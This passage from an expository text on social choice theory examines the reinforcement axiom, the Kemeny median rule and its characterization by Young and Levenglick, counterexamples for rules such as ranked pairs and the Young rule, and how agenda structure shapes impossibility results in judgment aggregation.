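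Merging the two electorates gives the seven-voter profile used throughout, for which the Slater rule still returns all three rankings. The Condorcet set rule fails in the same way. Both rules depend only on which side wins each comparison, and the seventh voter does not change any winner.

Under the median rule, the seventh voter does change the result. Among the first six voters, abc, bca and cab tie with a total support of 10 each. The seventh agrees with abc on all three comparisons and with each of the other two rankings on only one. The totals become 13, 11 and 11, so the rule returns only abc.

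### Kemeny's median and mean

The Borda rule, by contrast, satisfies reinforcement but does not always follow a consistent majority. In the earlier example with three abc voters and two bca voters, the majority ranking is abc but the Borda ranking is bac.

John Kemeny, who introduced the rule now named after him, faced a similar choice. Kemeny measured how far apart two rankings are and proposed two ways to find a consensus. The *median* minimizes the sum of the distances to the voters' rankings, and the *mean* minimizes the sum of their squares. For the same five voters the two disagree:

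| Ranking | Distance to abc (three voters) | Distance to bca (two voters) | Sum of distances | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| bac | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| bca | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

The median is abc and the mean is bac. Both methods satisfy reinforcement because sums of squared distances, like sums of distances, add when electorates merge. Kemeny did not choose between them. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, argued for the median because, unlike the mean, it respects majorities.

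### The only ranking rule with both properties

Young and Levenglick proved that the Kemeny rule is the only ranking rule that is *neutral* (treats all alternatives alike), satisfies reinforcement and respects majorities in a sense they define. The theorem covers rules that can return several tied rankings and that apply to electorates of every size.

Their majority condition concerns adjacent alternatives in a returned ranking. If a majority prefers x to y, no returned ranking may place y directly above x. If x and y tie and are adjacent in a returned ranking, swapping them must give another returned ranking. Unlike majority preservation, this condition also applies when the majorities form a cycle.

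For three alternatives, the seven-voter profile shows how the proof works. We can split its voters into three groups:

| Group | Majority set | Rankings the rule must return |
|---|---|---|
| abc, bca, cab | {aPb, bPc, cPa} | abc, bca, cab |
| abc, cab | {aPb} | abc, acb, cab |
| abc, bca | {bPc} | abc, bac, bca |

Majority preservation determines the last two rows. In the second group, for example, the voters agree only on aPb, so the rule must return every ranking with a above b.

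The first row is the Condorcet profile. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a leaves this profile unchanged, so by neutrality it must also leave the set of returned rankings unchanged. The rule must therefore return abc, bca and cab, or the three reverse rankings, or all six. Suppose it returned the reverse ranking bac. If a voter with the ranking bac then joined, reinforcement would require the rule to return only bac for the four voters. But their only majority is for bPc, since the other two comparisons are tied, so majority preservation requires the rule to return abc, bac and bca. This contradiction rules out the reverse rankings.

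Only the ranking abc appears in all three rows, so a neutral rule with both properties must return abc for the seven voters, as the Kemeny rule does.

Young and Levenglick also show that the result depends only on the margins of the pairwise votes. Let P and P′ be two electorates with the same margins, and let Q contain P's voters with their rankings reversed. Every comparison is tied in P and Q together, so the rule returns every ranking, and adding P and Q to P′ leaves the result of P′ unchanged. Every comparison is also tied in Q and P′ together, so adding them to P leaves the result of P unchanged. Both additions produce the same electorate, so P and P′ have the same result.

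Whenever abc is a Kemeny ranking of three alternatives, the margins are a sum of parts like those in the table, each either a balanced cycle or a majority on a single pair. The rule returns abc for every part, so reinforcement determines the result for the whole electorate.

For four or more alternatives, the proof treats each ranking as a point with one coordinate for every pair of alternatives. These points are the corners of a solid, and the Kemeny rule picks the corner furthest in the direction given by the margins. For any rule with reinforcement, the margins that lead to a given ranking form a convex region, so a flat boundary separates the regions of any two rankings. Young and Levenglick find that the boundaries between the regions of neighbouring corners are the same as the Kemeny rule's. A corner that does better than all its neighbours does better than every other corner, so the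 two rules agree everywhere.

### Why six other rules must fail

Lang and colleagues conclude from this theorem that the Condorcet set, Slater, ranked agenda, leximax, Young and minimal profile change rules violate reinforcement, because all six are neutral on rankings and follow a consistent majority.

This argument leaves a small gap, because Young and Levenglick's majority condition differs from majority preservation, and the Young rule satisfies only the latter. To make the majorities in the Condorcet profile consistent, the rule removes one of the three voters. The remaining two agree on a single comparison, so the rule returns every ranking that contains it. Together, the three possible removals give all six rankings. One of them is bac, which places b directly above a although a majority prefers a.

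The gap can be closed because Young and Levenglick's proof uses only a weaker condition, which reinforcement and majority preservation together imply. The condition is that if an alternative x ties with every other alternative and the rule returns a ranking R, then it also returns every ranking that differs from R only in the position of x. To derive it, suppose we add many pairs of voters to the electorate. In each pair, one voter has R with x moved to the top and the other has R with x moved to the bottom. Among the new voters, x ties with every other alternative and the rest are in the order of R, so the rule returns R with x in any position. With enough new voters, the merged electorate has the same majority set as the new voters alone, and so the same result. By reinforcement, the rule also returns every ranking in this result for the original electorate.

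Under the weaker condition, Young and Levenglick find only two neutral rules that satisfy reinforcement besides the Kemeny rule. One always reverses the Kemeny rankings and the other returns every ranking for every profile, and majority preservation excludes both.

The Young rule violates reinforcement with only four voters. It returns all six rankings for the three-voter Condorcet profile and bac for a single voter who ranks the alternatives bac, so reinforcement requires it to return only bac for the four together. But their majority set is {bPc}, which is consistent, so the rule removes no voters and returns abc, bac and bca.

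### Ranked pairs and the fourth alternative

Ranked pairs, the ranked agenda rule for rankings, cannot fail reinforcement in an election with three alternatives. If the majorities form a cycle, the rule keeps the two largest and overrules the smallest. The Kemeny rule does the same, because overruling the smallest majority loses the least support. The two rules also treat ties in the same way.

Nehring and Pivato explain that knowing which majorities are larger than others is enough with three alternatives but not with four, where a group may have to choose between overruling one large majority and overruling two smaller ones. The Kemeny rule makes this choice by adding up the margins, whereas ranked pairs always protects the largest majority.

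Ranked pairs then violates reinforcement, as an example with twelve voters shows. The first six voters have the rankings cabd, abdc, cbda, bdac, cdab and dabc. If we ignore c, two voters have each of the rankings abd, bda and dab, as in the Slater example. Since c is first in three rankings and last in the other three, it ties with every other alternative. The other six voters have the same rankings with b and c exchanged, so they become bacd, acdb, bcda, cdab, bdac and dacb.

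| Comparison | Votes among the first six | Votes among the second six | Votes among all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| dPa | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| aPb | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| bPd | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| aPc | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| cPd | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| bPc | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Among the first six, three equal majorities form a cycle. Ranked pairs can overrule any one of them, so it returns every ranking in which a, b and d appear in the order abd, bda or dab, with c in any position. For the second six, it returns every ranking in which a, c and d appear in the order acd, cda or dac, with b in any position. Eight rankings are in both results: abcd, acbd, bcda, cbda, bdac, cdab, dabc and dacb.

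Reinforcement requires the merged electorate to return all eight rankings. But dPa now has the most votes, so ranked pairs accepts it first and returns only the six rankings with d above a. It leaves out abcd and acbd, although both halves of the electorate returned them. Leximax gives the same results, so it fails too. The median rule returns all eight, because each has a total support of 38.

### Electing a winner

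The Kemeny rule's success depends on comparing whole rankings. Young and Levenglick also prove that no rule for electing winners satisfies reinforcement if it elects exactly the unbeaten alternatives whenever any exist.

The six voters from the Slater example show why. Every alternative loses to another, but the rule must elect at least one, say a. Seven more voters join, four with acb and three with cab. They prefer a to c by four votes to three and unanimously prefer a to b, so on their own they elect only a. Reinforcement then requires all thirteen voters to elect only a. But c now beats a by seven votes to six and b by nine to four, so the rule must elect c. If the six voters elect b or c instead of a, the same argument works after renaming the alternatives.

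A group choosing winners therefore has to choose between the two principles. Young had already proved that the rules that satisfy reinforcement and treat all voters and alternatives alike are exactly those that give points for each position in a voter's ranking, such as Borda and plurality, with further sets of points to break ties if necessary.

A similar conflict can arise when only one voter joins. In the *no-show paradox*, a voter gets a better result by not voting. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) studies homogeneous rules that always elect a Condorcet winner. It finds that with three candidates, the only such rules that avoid the paradox are maximin, which compares candidates by their worst pairwise results, and rules that break some of its ties.

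### Duplicating every voter

Homogeneity is much easier to satisfy than reinforcement. Duplicating every voter leaves the majority set unchanged, so the Condorcet set and Slater rules return the same result. Duplication also preserves the order of the propositions by support, which is all that the ranked agenda and leximax rules use. But Lang and colleagues show that the Young and minimal profile change rules violate homogeneity. The Young rule removes whole voters to make the majority set consistent, and the minimal profile change rule reverses whole judgments. The number of removals or reversals needed does not always double when the electorate does.

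For the Young rule, Lang and colleagues rely on an example about electing winners that Young published in 1977. The same thing happens in this election with eleven voters and five alternatives:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | bcdea |
| 2 | cdaeb |
| 2 | dabec |
| 2 | abced |
| 2 | eabcd |
| 1 | ebcda |

The Young voting rule elects the alternative that needs the fewest voters removed to become unbeaten. Here a loses only to d, by seven votes to four. Removing the three voters who rank a last turns this defeat into a tie. Alternatives b, c and d each lose to another alternative by at least five votes, so each needs at least five removals.

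Alternative e loses to each of the other four by six votes to five. No voter ranks all four above e, but each of the first eight voters ranks three of them above it. Removing one of these voters turns three of the defeats into ties and widens the fourth. Removing two voters is still not enough, but removing one from each of the first three rows is. So e needs three removals and ties with a.

With 22 voters, a loses to d by fourteen votes to eight and needs six removals, but e now needs only four. Removing one voter from each of the first four rows leaves e tied with every other alternative, at nine votes each. The equivalent in the original electorate would have been removing half a voter from each of those four rows. Duplicating the voters therefore breaks the tie in favour of e.

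Lang and colleagues' example for the minimal profile change rule also has eleven voters, but its propositions do not compare alternatives:

| Voters | p and r | p and s | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no |
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| Votes for yes | 6 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

The majority accepts the first three propositions and rejects the fourth. This is inconsistent, because "p and r" implies p, which together with q implies "p and q". There are three ways to repair it:

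| Repair | Reversals with 11 voters | Reversals with 22 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Stop accepting "p and r" and "p and s" | 2 | 2 |
| Stop accepting q | 2 | 3 |
| Stop rejecting "p and q" | 3 | 5 |

With 11 voters, the first two repairs tie. With 22 voters, a proposition loses its majority when the vote is tied 11 to 11. Removing a majority of 12 to 10 takes one reversal, the same as for 6 to 5, but removing a majority of 14 to 8 takes three, compared with two for 7 to 4. The rule therefore returns only the result of the first repair.

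The same rounding occurs on the preference agenda with four alternatives. Suppose two voters have the ranking bdac, two have cdab and one has abcd. The majority for dPa is four to one, and aPb, aPc, bPc, bPd and cPd each win by three to two. Reversing dPa twice gives abcd, and reversing two of the narrow majorities once each can give bcda, bdac or dabc, so all four rankings tie. If every voter is duplicated, dPa needs three reversals but the narrow majorities still need only one each, so abcd drops out. This is also a direct failure of reinforcement, since the two groups of five had identical results.

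### The median rule on other agendas

Young and Levenglick's theorem depends on the symmetry of rankings. Neutrality determined the result for the Condorcet profile because the alternatives can be interchanged. Most agendas have few such symmetries, so neutrality does little to restrict the rules on them. Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, therefore replace neutrality and majority preservation with stronger axioms that work on other agendas.

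The first is *supermajority efficiency*. The group must not return a judgment set if another set keeps at least as many majorities of size *k* or larger for every *k*, and more for some *k*. This implies majority preservation when there are no ties, but it does not determine whether to keep one large majority or two smaller ones.

Nehring and Pivato then require the group to make these choices consistently. A group might face the same type of problem twice, with different votes. In one case it overrules a majority with a margin of 40% to keep two with margins of 20%. In the other it overrules two with margins of 25% to keep one of 35%. Each choice can be efficient on its own. But the opposite choices would together have kept margins of 40%, 25% and 25% instead of 35%, 20% and 20%. *Ensemble supermajority efficiency* excludes such combinations by treating any number of separate problems as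 one large problem.

Their other two axioms are reinforcement and *continuity*. Continuity requires that if a rule returns a judgment set for profiles that approach a limit, it also returns that set at the limit. This excludes, for example, a median rule that always breaks ties in a fixed order.

The theorem also requires the agenda to be *thick*. Write each judgment set as a list of numbers, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The average of the voters' lists then gives the margin on each issue. An agenda is thick if the possible lists of margins fill a region with as many dimensions as there are issues. The agendas for rankings and for conjunction are thick. An agenda on which voters must name committees of a fixed size is not, because the margins always have the same sum. On every thick agenda, the median rule is the only rule that satisfies ensemble supermajority efficiency, continuity and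 reinforcement.

Ensemble supermajority efficiency and continuity imply that the rule belongs to Nehring and Pivato's family of rules that assign a value to every margin. Reinforcement then forces this value to be proportional to the margin, as the twelve voters in the ranked pairs example illustrate. In the merged electorate, dPa has a margin of 1/3, and aPb, bPd, aPc and cPd each have a margin of 1/6. The rankings abcd and acbd overrule the majority for dPa, and the other six overrule two of the smaller majorities. Reinforcement requires all eight rankings to tie, so a margin of 1/3 must have the same value as two margins of 1/6 combined. A rule that squares the margins returns only the six rankings that keep dPa, and one that takes their square roots returns only abcd and acbd.

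Nehring and Pivato also consider agendas on which some issues count for more than others. For instance, a court might give more weight to the conditions for liability than to the verdict. Thickness alone is then not enough. One sufficient condition is that every combination of majorities can occur and that some inconsistent combination has closest rational substitutes (those with no other rational judgment set in between) at different distances from it. Rankings meet this condition. Another is that the agenda is thick and has two rational judgment sets that differ on at least three issues with no other rational set between them. Rankings do not meet it, because a series of swaps between adjacent alternatives connects any two rankings. The conjunction agenda meets neither condition, so the weighted theorem does not cover the simplest version of the court's problem.

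Some agendas really are exceptions. If a committee may have any size between two limits and the candidates have different weights, rules that raise margins to some other power also satisfy all the axioms.

### Reinforcement without a majority axiom

The Borda and Kemeny rules both satisfy reinforcement, and Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, asks what else they have in common. In a *bivariate scoring rule*, each voter gives every comparison in their ranking a number of points that depends on the positions of the two alternatives. The group adopts the ranking whose comparisons have the most points in total. As with Dietrich's scoring rules, one point for every comparison gives the Kemeny rule, and points equal to the difference in position give the Borda rule.

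Lederer lets the group rank only some of the alternatives that the voters have ranked, for example because the others have become unavailable. The main new axiom requires that if the group ranks only alternatives that are next to each other in a winning ranking, their order in that ranking is still a winning one. Together with reinforcement, continuity and basic fairness conditions, this axiom characterizes the bivariate scoring rules.

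One further condition, that unavailable alternatives must not affect the result, separates the Kemeny rule from the rest. In Lederer's example, three voters have abcd, two have bcda and two have cdab, and the group has to rank only a, b and c. Deleting d gives the seven-voter profile, and the Kemeny ranking is abc. But if the voters' points for a, b and c still depend on their positions among all four alternatives, the Borda scores are 11 for a, 12 for b and 13 for c, so the Borda ranking is cba, the reverse of the Kemeny ranking.

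None of Lederer's axioms refers to majorities, but together they imply majority rule on two alternatives, so even someone who does not regard Condorcet's principle as basic can arrive at the Kemeny rule. Reinforcement is still essential, because without it, a rule that returns all the Borda rankings together with all the Kemeny rankings would satisfy the remaining axioms for bivariate scoring rules.

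### Whether a group should want reinforcement

Nehring and Pivato distinguish two aims a group may have. If it wants a compromise, it can treat each voter's disagreement with the result as a burden. A judgment set that minimizes the total burden in each of two groups also minimizes it in the combined group, so reinforcement is a natural requirement.

Reinforcement is less obvious if the group instead treats its members' judgments as evidence and wants the conclusion they best support. Suppose one group unanimously accepts a proposition and another is almost evenly divided on it. Together they have a clear majority for the proposition, but one well short of unanimity. Nehring and Pivato argue that the merged votes are a different kind of evidence from either group's votes alone, and may reasonably support a conclusion other than the one both groups reached.

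This objection depends on how the voters formed their judgments. If they judge independently and are equally reliable, the odds that a proposition is true depend only on the difference between the votes for and against it. These differences add up when groups merge, so unanimity adds nothing beyond the number of votes. It could add something if voters' errors are related, for instance because they share sources. Nehring and Pivato themselves think there is a good case for the median rule even when the aim is to weigh evidence. They argue that a change of opinion in one part of the electorate should shift the balance between two conclusions in the same way, whatever the rest of the electorate thinks. With continuity, this principle implies reinforcement.

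A group may also care most about its least satisfied member. Lang and colleagues consider a rule that minimizes the largest distance between the result and any voter. Suppose there are three unconnected propositions, and one voter accepts all of them while another accepts none. Each of the six mixed judgment sets is at most two judgments away from both voters, so the rule returns all six. A third voter then joins who accepts only the second and third propositions. Reinforcement would require this voter's judgments to be the only result, but the rule still returns five of the six mixed sets, because each of them is at most two judgments away from every voter. Under reinforcement every additional voter helps break ties, whereas under this rule a voter does so only if some of the tied results would leave them worse off than everybody else.

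Perhaps the most serious drawback of reinforcement is that it limits how well a group can protect its largest majorities. On general agendas, Nehring and Pivato's axioms lead to the median rule, which can reject a proposition that every voter accepts, as it does with four or more sites in the inspectors' example. This cannot happen on the preference agenda, but a milder version of the conflict can. Nehring and Pivato describe a condition called *core selection*, which requires a group to avoid overruling any majority above a certain size whenever it can. Leximax satisfies this condition on every agenda. In the election with twelve voters, the group can keep the eight-to-four majority for dPa by overruling two majorities of seven to five. Core selection therefore excludes the ranking abcd, which reinforcement requires.

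## The preference agenda compared with other agendas

An axiom that excludes few rules on one agenda can exclude almost all of them on another, because the propositions are connected in different ways. The table compares six agendas by the properties that determine which rules can satisfy independence. An agenda is path-connected if chains of conditional entailments lead from every proposition to every other. It has even-number negation if some minimal inconsistent set becomes consistent when an even number of its propositions are negated. The last column lists the rules that satisfy independence, preserve unanimity and always return one rational judgment set. For rankings and winners, k ≥ 3 is the number of alternatives.

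| Agenda | Largest minimal inconsistent set | Path-connected? | Even-number negation? | Surviving independent rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected propositions | 2 | No | No | Any unanimity-preserving rule for each issue, such as majority voting |
| p, q, "p and q" | 3 | No | Yes | Acceptance only if everyone in a fixed group accepts |
| p, q, "p if and only if q" | 3 | Yes | No | Parity rules within a fixed group of odd size |
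| Strict rankings | k | Yes | Yes | Dictatorships |
| Weak rankings | k | Yes | Yes | Dictatorships |
| Winner only | k | Yes | Yes | Dictatorships |

For weak rankings, the larger minimal inconsistent sets are cycles with at least one strict comparison, such as {aRb, bRc, not-aRc}. Dietrich and List show that this agenda passes both tests, but the resulting theorem is slightly weaker than Arrow's because independence in judgment aggregation is stricter than Arrow's version when voters can be indifferent. Suppose voter 1 decides every pair on which they have a strict preference, and voter 2 decides the rest. This rule satisfies Arrow's independence condition and counts as a dictatorship in his theorem. It violates independence in judgment aggregation because the group's judgment on xRy depends on whether voter 1 also accepts yRx.

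The winner-only row follows from the definitions. A set of comparisons with no contradictory pair violates the winner constraint only if every alternative loses at least once. A minimal inconsistent set of this kind therefore contains exactly k comparisons, one defeat for each alternative.

With four alternatives, a chain of implications leads from aPb to its negation, bPa. If the group accepts dPa and bPd, then after adding aPb, a, b and d have each lost a comparison, so c must win and the group must accept cPa. If it instead accepts bPc and aPd, then after adding cPa, a, c and d have each lost, so b must win and the group must accept bPa. Similar chains reach all the other comparisons. The agenda also has even-number negation, because reversing aPb and bPc in {aPb, bPc, cPa, aPd} gives the ranking cbad. These axioms therefore imply dictatorship even when the group only needs a winner, at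 least if its voters face the same weak constraint.

Other agendas lead to dictatorship too. In the group identification problem, people judge which individuals belong to a social group, given that at least one does and at least one does not. List and Puppe (2007) report in *Judgment aggregation* that this agenda passes both tests. With three individuals, it has the same structure as the preference agenda for three alternatives, because in both, a rational person accepts one or two of three propositions.

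An agenda's row can also depend on what its words mean. Consider p, q and "if p then q". If the implication is false only when p is true and q is false, this is the conjunction agenda in another form, because rejecting the implication means accepting "p and not-q". In everyday speech, though, a false p does not make "if p then q" true. On that reading, the only excluded combination is accepting p and the implication while rejecting q. The agenda then has the same structure as the cabinet's budget agenda, and List and Puppe describe an independent rule for it that decides q by majority and requires three quarters of the votes for p and for the implication. If both reach that threshold, at least half of the voters accept both and therefore accept q. The connections in a strict ranking do not depend on interpretation in this way, because transitivity fixes them.

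### The "if and only if" agenda

Let r stand for "p if and only if q". A rational person accepts an odd number of p, q and r, so four combinations are irrational:

- {p, q, not-r}
- {p, not-q, r}
- {not-p, q, r}
- {not-p, not-q, not-r}

Each of these sets is minimally inconsistent, since any two of its members are consistent. Given q, accepting p commits a person to r, and given not-q, accepting r commits them to not-p. So p leads to its own negation in two steps, and by symmetry every proposition leads to every other. But negating two members of any of these sets gives another inconsistent set on the list, so the agenda lacks even-number negation.

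To find all the independent rules, suppose one voter changes their mind about p and q but not about r. The group's judgment on r stays the same, by independence. The group must still accept an odd number of propositions, so it changes its judgments on both p and q or on neither.

When a voter switches on p and q, whether the group's judgment on p changes can depend only on how the other voters judge p, and whether its judgment on q changes can depend only on how they judge q. The others can hold any combination of views on p and q, so the two changes can always coincide only if neither depends on the others' views. Each voter's switch therefore either always reverses the group's judgment or never does. Repeating the argument with p and r extends this result to all three issues.

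Let M be the set of voters whose switches always reverse the group's judgment. If everyone rejects p, the group rejects it, and each member of M who then switches reverses the group's judgment. The group therefore accepts p exactly when an odd number of members of M do. Since the group must accept p when everyone does, M has an odd number of members.

If M has one member, the rule is a dictatorship. If the rule treats all voters alike, M must contain all of them, which is possible only when the number of voters is odd. List and Puppe explain that the agendas without even-number negation are exactly those with the same structure as a set of propositions built with only "not" and "if and only if".

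### Relabelling the alternatives

On the preference agenda, exchanging the names of alternatives can turn any comparison into any other. Renaming a as c and b as d turns aPb into cPd, and exchanging a and b turns aPb into its negation. A renamed ranking is still a ranking, so neutrality has a natural meaning. If we rename the alternatives in every voter's ranking, the result should change in the same way. A rule that violates neutrality favours some alternatives because of their names.

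On the conjunction agenda, by contrast, the only relabelling that keeps rational judgment sets rational swaps p and q. No such relabelling turns p into "p and q" or into not-p, so neutrality in this sense requires very little.

Endriss defines neutrality differently, in a way that works on any agenda. If exactly the same voters accept two propositions, the group must accept both or neither. The unanimity-threshold rule violates this on the conjunction agenda, since a lone judge can secure a rejection but not an acceptance. This may be reasonable, since the court may want stronger support for finding someone liable than for clearing them.

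On rankings the two definitions come apart, as these seven voters show:

| Voters | Ranking | Accept aPb? | Accept cPd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | abcd | yes | yes |
| 2 | cabd | yes | yes |
| 3 | bdca | no | no |

Five of the seven voters accept bPc, five accept cPa, and four accept aPb, so the majority judgments form a cycle. The median rule rejects aPb, which has the smallest majority of the three, and returns the ranking bcad. This ranking includes cPd, although the same four voters support aPb and cPd. The median rule therefore violates Endriss's axiom, but it still treats all alternatives alike. It treats aPb and cPd differently because they are connected differently to the other comparisons in this profile.

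Like the preference agenda, the "if and only if" agenda has a symmetry that turns p into not-p. Exchanging yes and no on both p and q leaves r ("p if and only if q") unchanged and turns rational judgment sets into rational ones. The symmetries of rankings also have an interpretation, because they correspond to equal treatment of candidates.

### How transitivity links supporters

Because every voter's ranking is transitive, the support for one comparison limits the support for others. Each voter accepts one or two of the comparisons in the cycle {aPb, bPc, cPa}. Writing n(p) for the number of voters who accept p, we get

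$$n \le n(aPb)+n(bPc)+n(cPa) \le 2n$$

If 80 of 100 voters accept aPb and 70 accept bPc, at least 50 accept both and therefore accept aPc. All 100 might accept aPc, since a voter who accepts only one of the first two comparisons can rank a and c either way.

Propositions on other agendas can be linked more tightly than those on the preference agenda, or not linked at all. If 80 of 100 judges accept p and 70 accept q, between 50 and 70 accept "p and q", and between 50 and 90 accept "p if and only if q". On both agendas, each judge's judgments on p and q determine that judge's judgment on the third proposition. A proposition unconnected to p and q could have any level of support.

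The comparisons in the preference agenda are linked in a way that ensures the median rule preserves any comparison everyone accepts. These links still allow any combination of majority judgments across the pairs of alternatives.

### Every pattern of majorities can occur

McGarvey proved in 1953 that for any choice of a winner for each pair of alternatives, some electorate's majorities match that choice exactly. The construction uses two voters for each pair. To make x beat y, one voter ranks x first, y second and the other alternatives below them in some order. The other voter ranks those alternatives first, in the opposite order, and puts x and y at the bottom, with x still above y. With four alternatives, for example, the two rankings that make a beat b are

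$$abcd \quad\text{and}\quad dcab$$

The two voters agree on aPb and disagree on the other five comparisons, so they add two to the margin for aPb and leave every other margin unchanged. If we add such a pair of voters for every pair of alternatives, each desired comparison wins by two votes. This takes k(k − 1) voters. Adding one more voter with any ranking makes the number of voters odd without reversing any majority. Repeating a pair of voters increases the majority for the comparison they agree on.

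For the cycle aPb, bPc, cPa, the construction uses six voters, two for each of the orderings abc, bca and cab. Three voters are enough, since the Condorcet profile produces the same cycle with one voter for each ordering.

The theorem makes it easier to find counterexamples on the preference agenda. For a rule that looks only at which side wins each comparison, such as the Slater rule, a theorist can choose any pattern of majorities without listing voters, because some electorate must produce it. This doesn't work on the conjunction agenda, because majorities there can never accept "p and q" while rejecting p.

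Nehring and Pivato (2010), in *Incoherent majorities*, ask which other agendas allow every pattern of majorities, and give a general test. A judgment set's total is the sum of its answers, counted as +1 for yes and −1 for no, with each answer multiplied by a weight for its issue. Every pattern can occur exactly when, for every choice of weights that are not all zero, some rational judgment set has a positive total. The conjunction agenda fails this test because the total is never positive when "p and q" has weight 1, p has weight −1 and q has weight 0.

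| What each voter submits | Can every pattern of majorities occur? |
|---|---|
| A strict ranking | Yes |
| A division of objects into classes | Yes |
| A network in which everyone is connected, directly or indirectly | Yes, with enough people |
| A connected network without loops (a tree) | No |

Trees lack the property because they have too few links. A tree on four people contains three of the six possible links, so each voter accepts exactly half of them, and the six links cannot all get majority support. Divisions into classes also lose the property if voters must use many classes. Nehring and Pivato find that, with a large number of objects, this happens once the required minimum number of classes exceeds about 29% of the number of objects, because too few pairs can then belong together.

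The "if and only if" agenda also allows all eight patterns. For example, if one voter accepts only p, another only q and a third only r, a majority rejects each of the three. The winner-only agenda has the property because it includes every ranking. Weak rankings lack it because every voter accepts at least one of xRy and yRx, so majorities cannot reject both.

McGarvey's construction needs two voters for each issue. Nehring and Pivato show that about twice as many voters as issues is enough for several important types of agenda, but some others need an extremely large electorate. They also point out that when every pattern of majorities can occur, rules that keep as much of the majority set as possible can be indecisive, because some patterns produce a great many equally good results.

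### Whether rankings are the special case

The preference agenda fits inside the general theory, but it took some work to show that Arrow's theorem does too. List and Pettit begin with Kenneth May's theorem of 1952 about choices between two alternatives. Majority voting is the only rule for such choices that treats voters alike, treats the alternatives alike and responds positively to extra support. A group can leave this simple case by adding alternatives or by adding connected propositions, and there is an impossibility theorem for each:

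| | Arrow | List and Pettit |
|---|---|---|
| What voters submit | Rankings of at least three alternatives | Judgments on at least p, q and "p and q" |
| What the result on one item may depend on | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Systematicity, which is stronger |
| Equality among voters | No dictator | All voters count equally, which is stronger |
| Unanimous agreement | The group must respect it | No requirement |

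Neither Arrow's theorem nor List and Pettit's follows directly from the other. List and Pettit's theorem, adapted to rankings, shows that no systematic rule treats all voters alike. It still allows rules that treat voters unequally without having a dictator. Arrow's theorem excludes those too, but it assumes the Pareto principle.

Dietrich and List closed the gap with two theorems. One generalizes Arrow's theorem and requires the agenda to be path-connected. The other assumes systematicity instead of independence, and requires only that the agenda have a minimal inconsistent set with at least three members and satisfy even-number negation. On such agendas, even without a unanimity axiom, every systematic rule either copies one voter's judgments or reverses them.

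The second theorem also covers partial orders, in which some alternatives may be incomparable. A group can accept xPy exactly when every member does, and treat all other pairs as incomparable. The result is always a partial order, and the rule satisfies independence and has no dictator. It isn't systematic, because one voter can block xPy but not its negation.

Arrow's theorem therefore depends on both transitivity and the requirement that the group rank every pair. When rejecting xPy no longer means accepting yPx, a rule that gives someone a veto becomes possible, as it is on the conjunction agenda. This is an unattractive way to escape the theorem. In their general paper on deciding proposition by proposition, Dietrich and List show that some individual must have a veto whenever two propositions that are not equivalent lead to each other through conditional entailments, as p and "p and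 q" do.

Mathematically, rankings are a special case, and among the hardest. The combination of path-connectedness and even-number negation is demanding, and Dietrich and List note that many decision problems in the literature lack it. Generalizing from Arrow's theorem alone would therefore be too pessimistic about other agendas.

### Translating judgments into preferences

Translating judgment aggregation into preference aggregation requires choosing what counts as an alternative. Dietrich and List rule out single propositions, because several can be true at once. If the alternatives are whole judgment sets, the translation requires adding each judge's ranking of the sets they did not submit.

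In the doctrinal paradox, ranking those sets by Hamming distance gives the judges these preferences:

| Judge's own view | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | only p, only q (tied) | neither |
| only p | neither | only q, p and q (tied) |
| only q | neither | only p, p and q (tied) |

Two of the three judges now prefer "neither" to "p and q", so the liable verdict loses to a judgment set that no judge holds. This result depends on the assumption about distance. The judge who accepts only p might care most about getting p right, and would then prefer "p and q" to "neither".

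Even with such an assumption, Arrow's theorem does not apply directly. It requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, and there are 75 ways to rank four alternatives with ties. Distance produces only four of these rankings, one for each rational judgment set. The translation also hides the logical structure by treating "only p" and "p and q" as unrelated alternatives. It no longer records that they agree about p, so one cannot state independence for single propositions.

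Suppose voters prefer one result to another if it agrees with their own judgments on every proposition where the other does. List and Puppe explain that any strategy-proof rule then uses only each voter's favourite judgment set, so the missing preferences do not matter for these rules. But such rules must be independent and monotonic, which excludes the median rule on rankings.

Robert Wilson's 1975 framework records only which combinations of yes and no are possible, so it covers preference rankings and court judgments equally well. But it cannot distinguish some agendas that differ in their propositions. For example, the agenda with p and "p or q" allows the same three combinations as the agenda with "p and q" and "if p then q", where the implication is false only if p is true and q is false. Only the first agenda contains a proposition without connectives. An axiom restricted to such propositions,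 like Mongin's weakened independence, therefore applies to p on the first agenda and to nothing on the second.

### Judgments about what must be true

*Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, 2026) extends the theory from plain yes-or-no judgments about facts to judgments about what is necessarily or possibly true. In modal logic, "necessarily p" means that p holds in every possible world accessible from the current one. The paper's simplest agenda contains "necessarily p", "necessarily necessarily p" and so on, but not p itself.

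Suppose ten worlds, numbered 0 to 9, form a ring, and from each one only the world three steps ahead is accessible. From the starting world, which lies outside the ring, worlds 0 to 3 are accessible. "Necessarily p" then means that p holds in worlds 0 to 3. Each further "necessarily" moves this stretch three steps along the ring, so "necessarily necessarily p" means that p holds in worlds 3 to 6. Because 3 and 10 have no common factor, the agenda eventually includes a proposition about each of the ten stretches of four neighbouring worlds.

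The overlaps between stretches connect the propositions. If p holds in worlds 9 to 2 and in worlds 2 to 5, it must hold in worlds 0 to 3. Accepting the first two claims and rejecting the third is therefore inconsistent, but any two of these three judgments are consistent. Such inconsistent sets play the same role as cycles in rankings, and chains of them connect all the unnegated propositions.

Nagai and Ono prove that dictatorships are the only rules on this agenda that respect unanimous judgments and satisfy *positive-negative neutrality*. This axiom requires that if the supporters of a proposition in one profile are exactly the supporters of its negation in another, the group must accept the proposition in the first profile if and only if it accepts the negation in the second. It implies independence. If a proposition has the same supporters in two profiles, we can compare both with a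 third profile in which exactly those voters support its negation, so the group must accept the proposition in both of the first two profiles or in neither.

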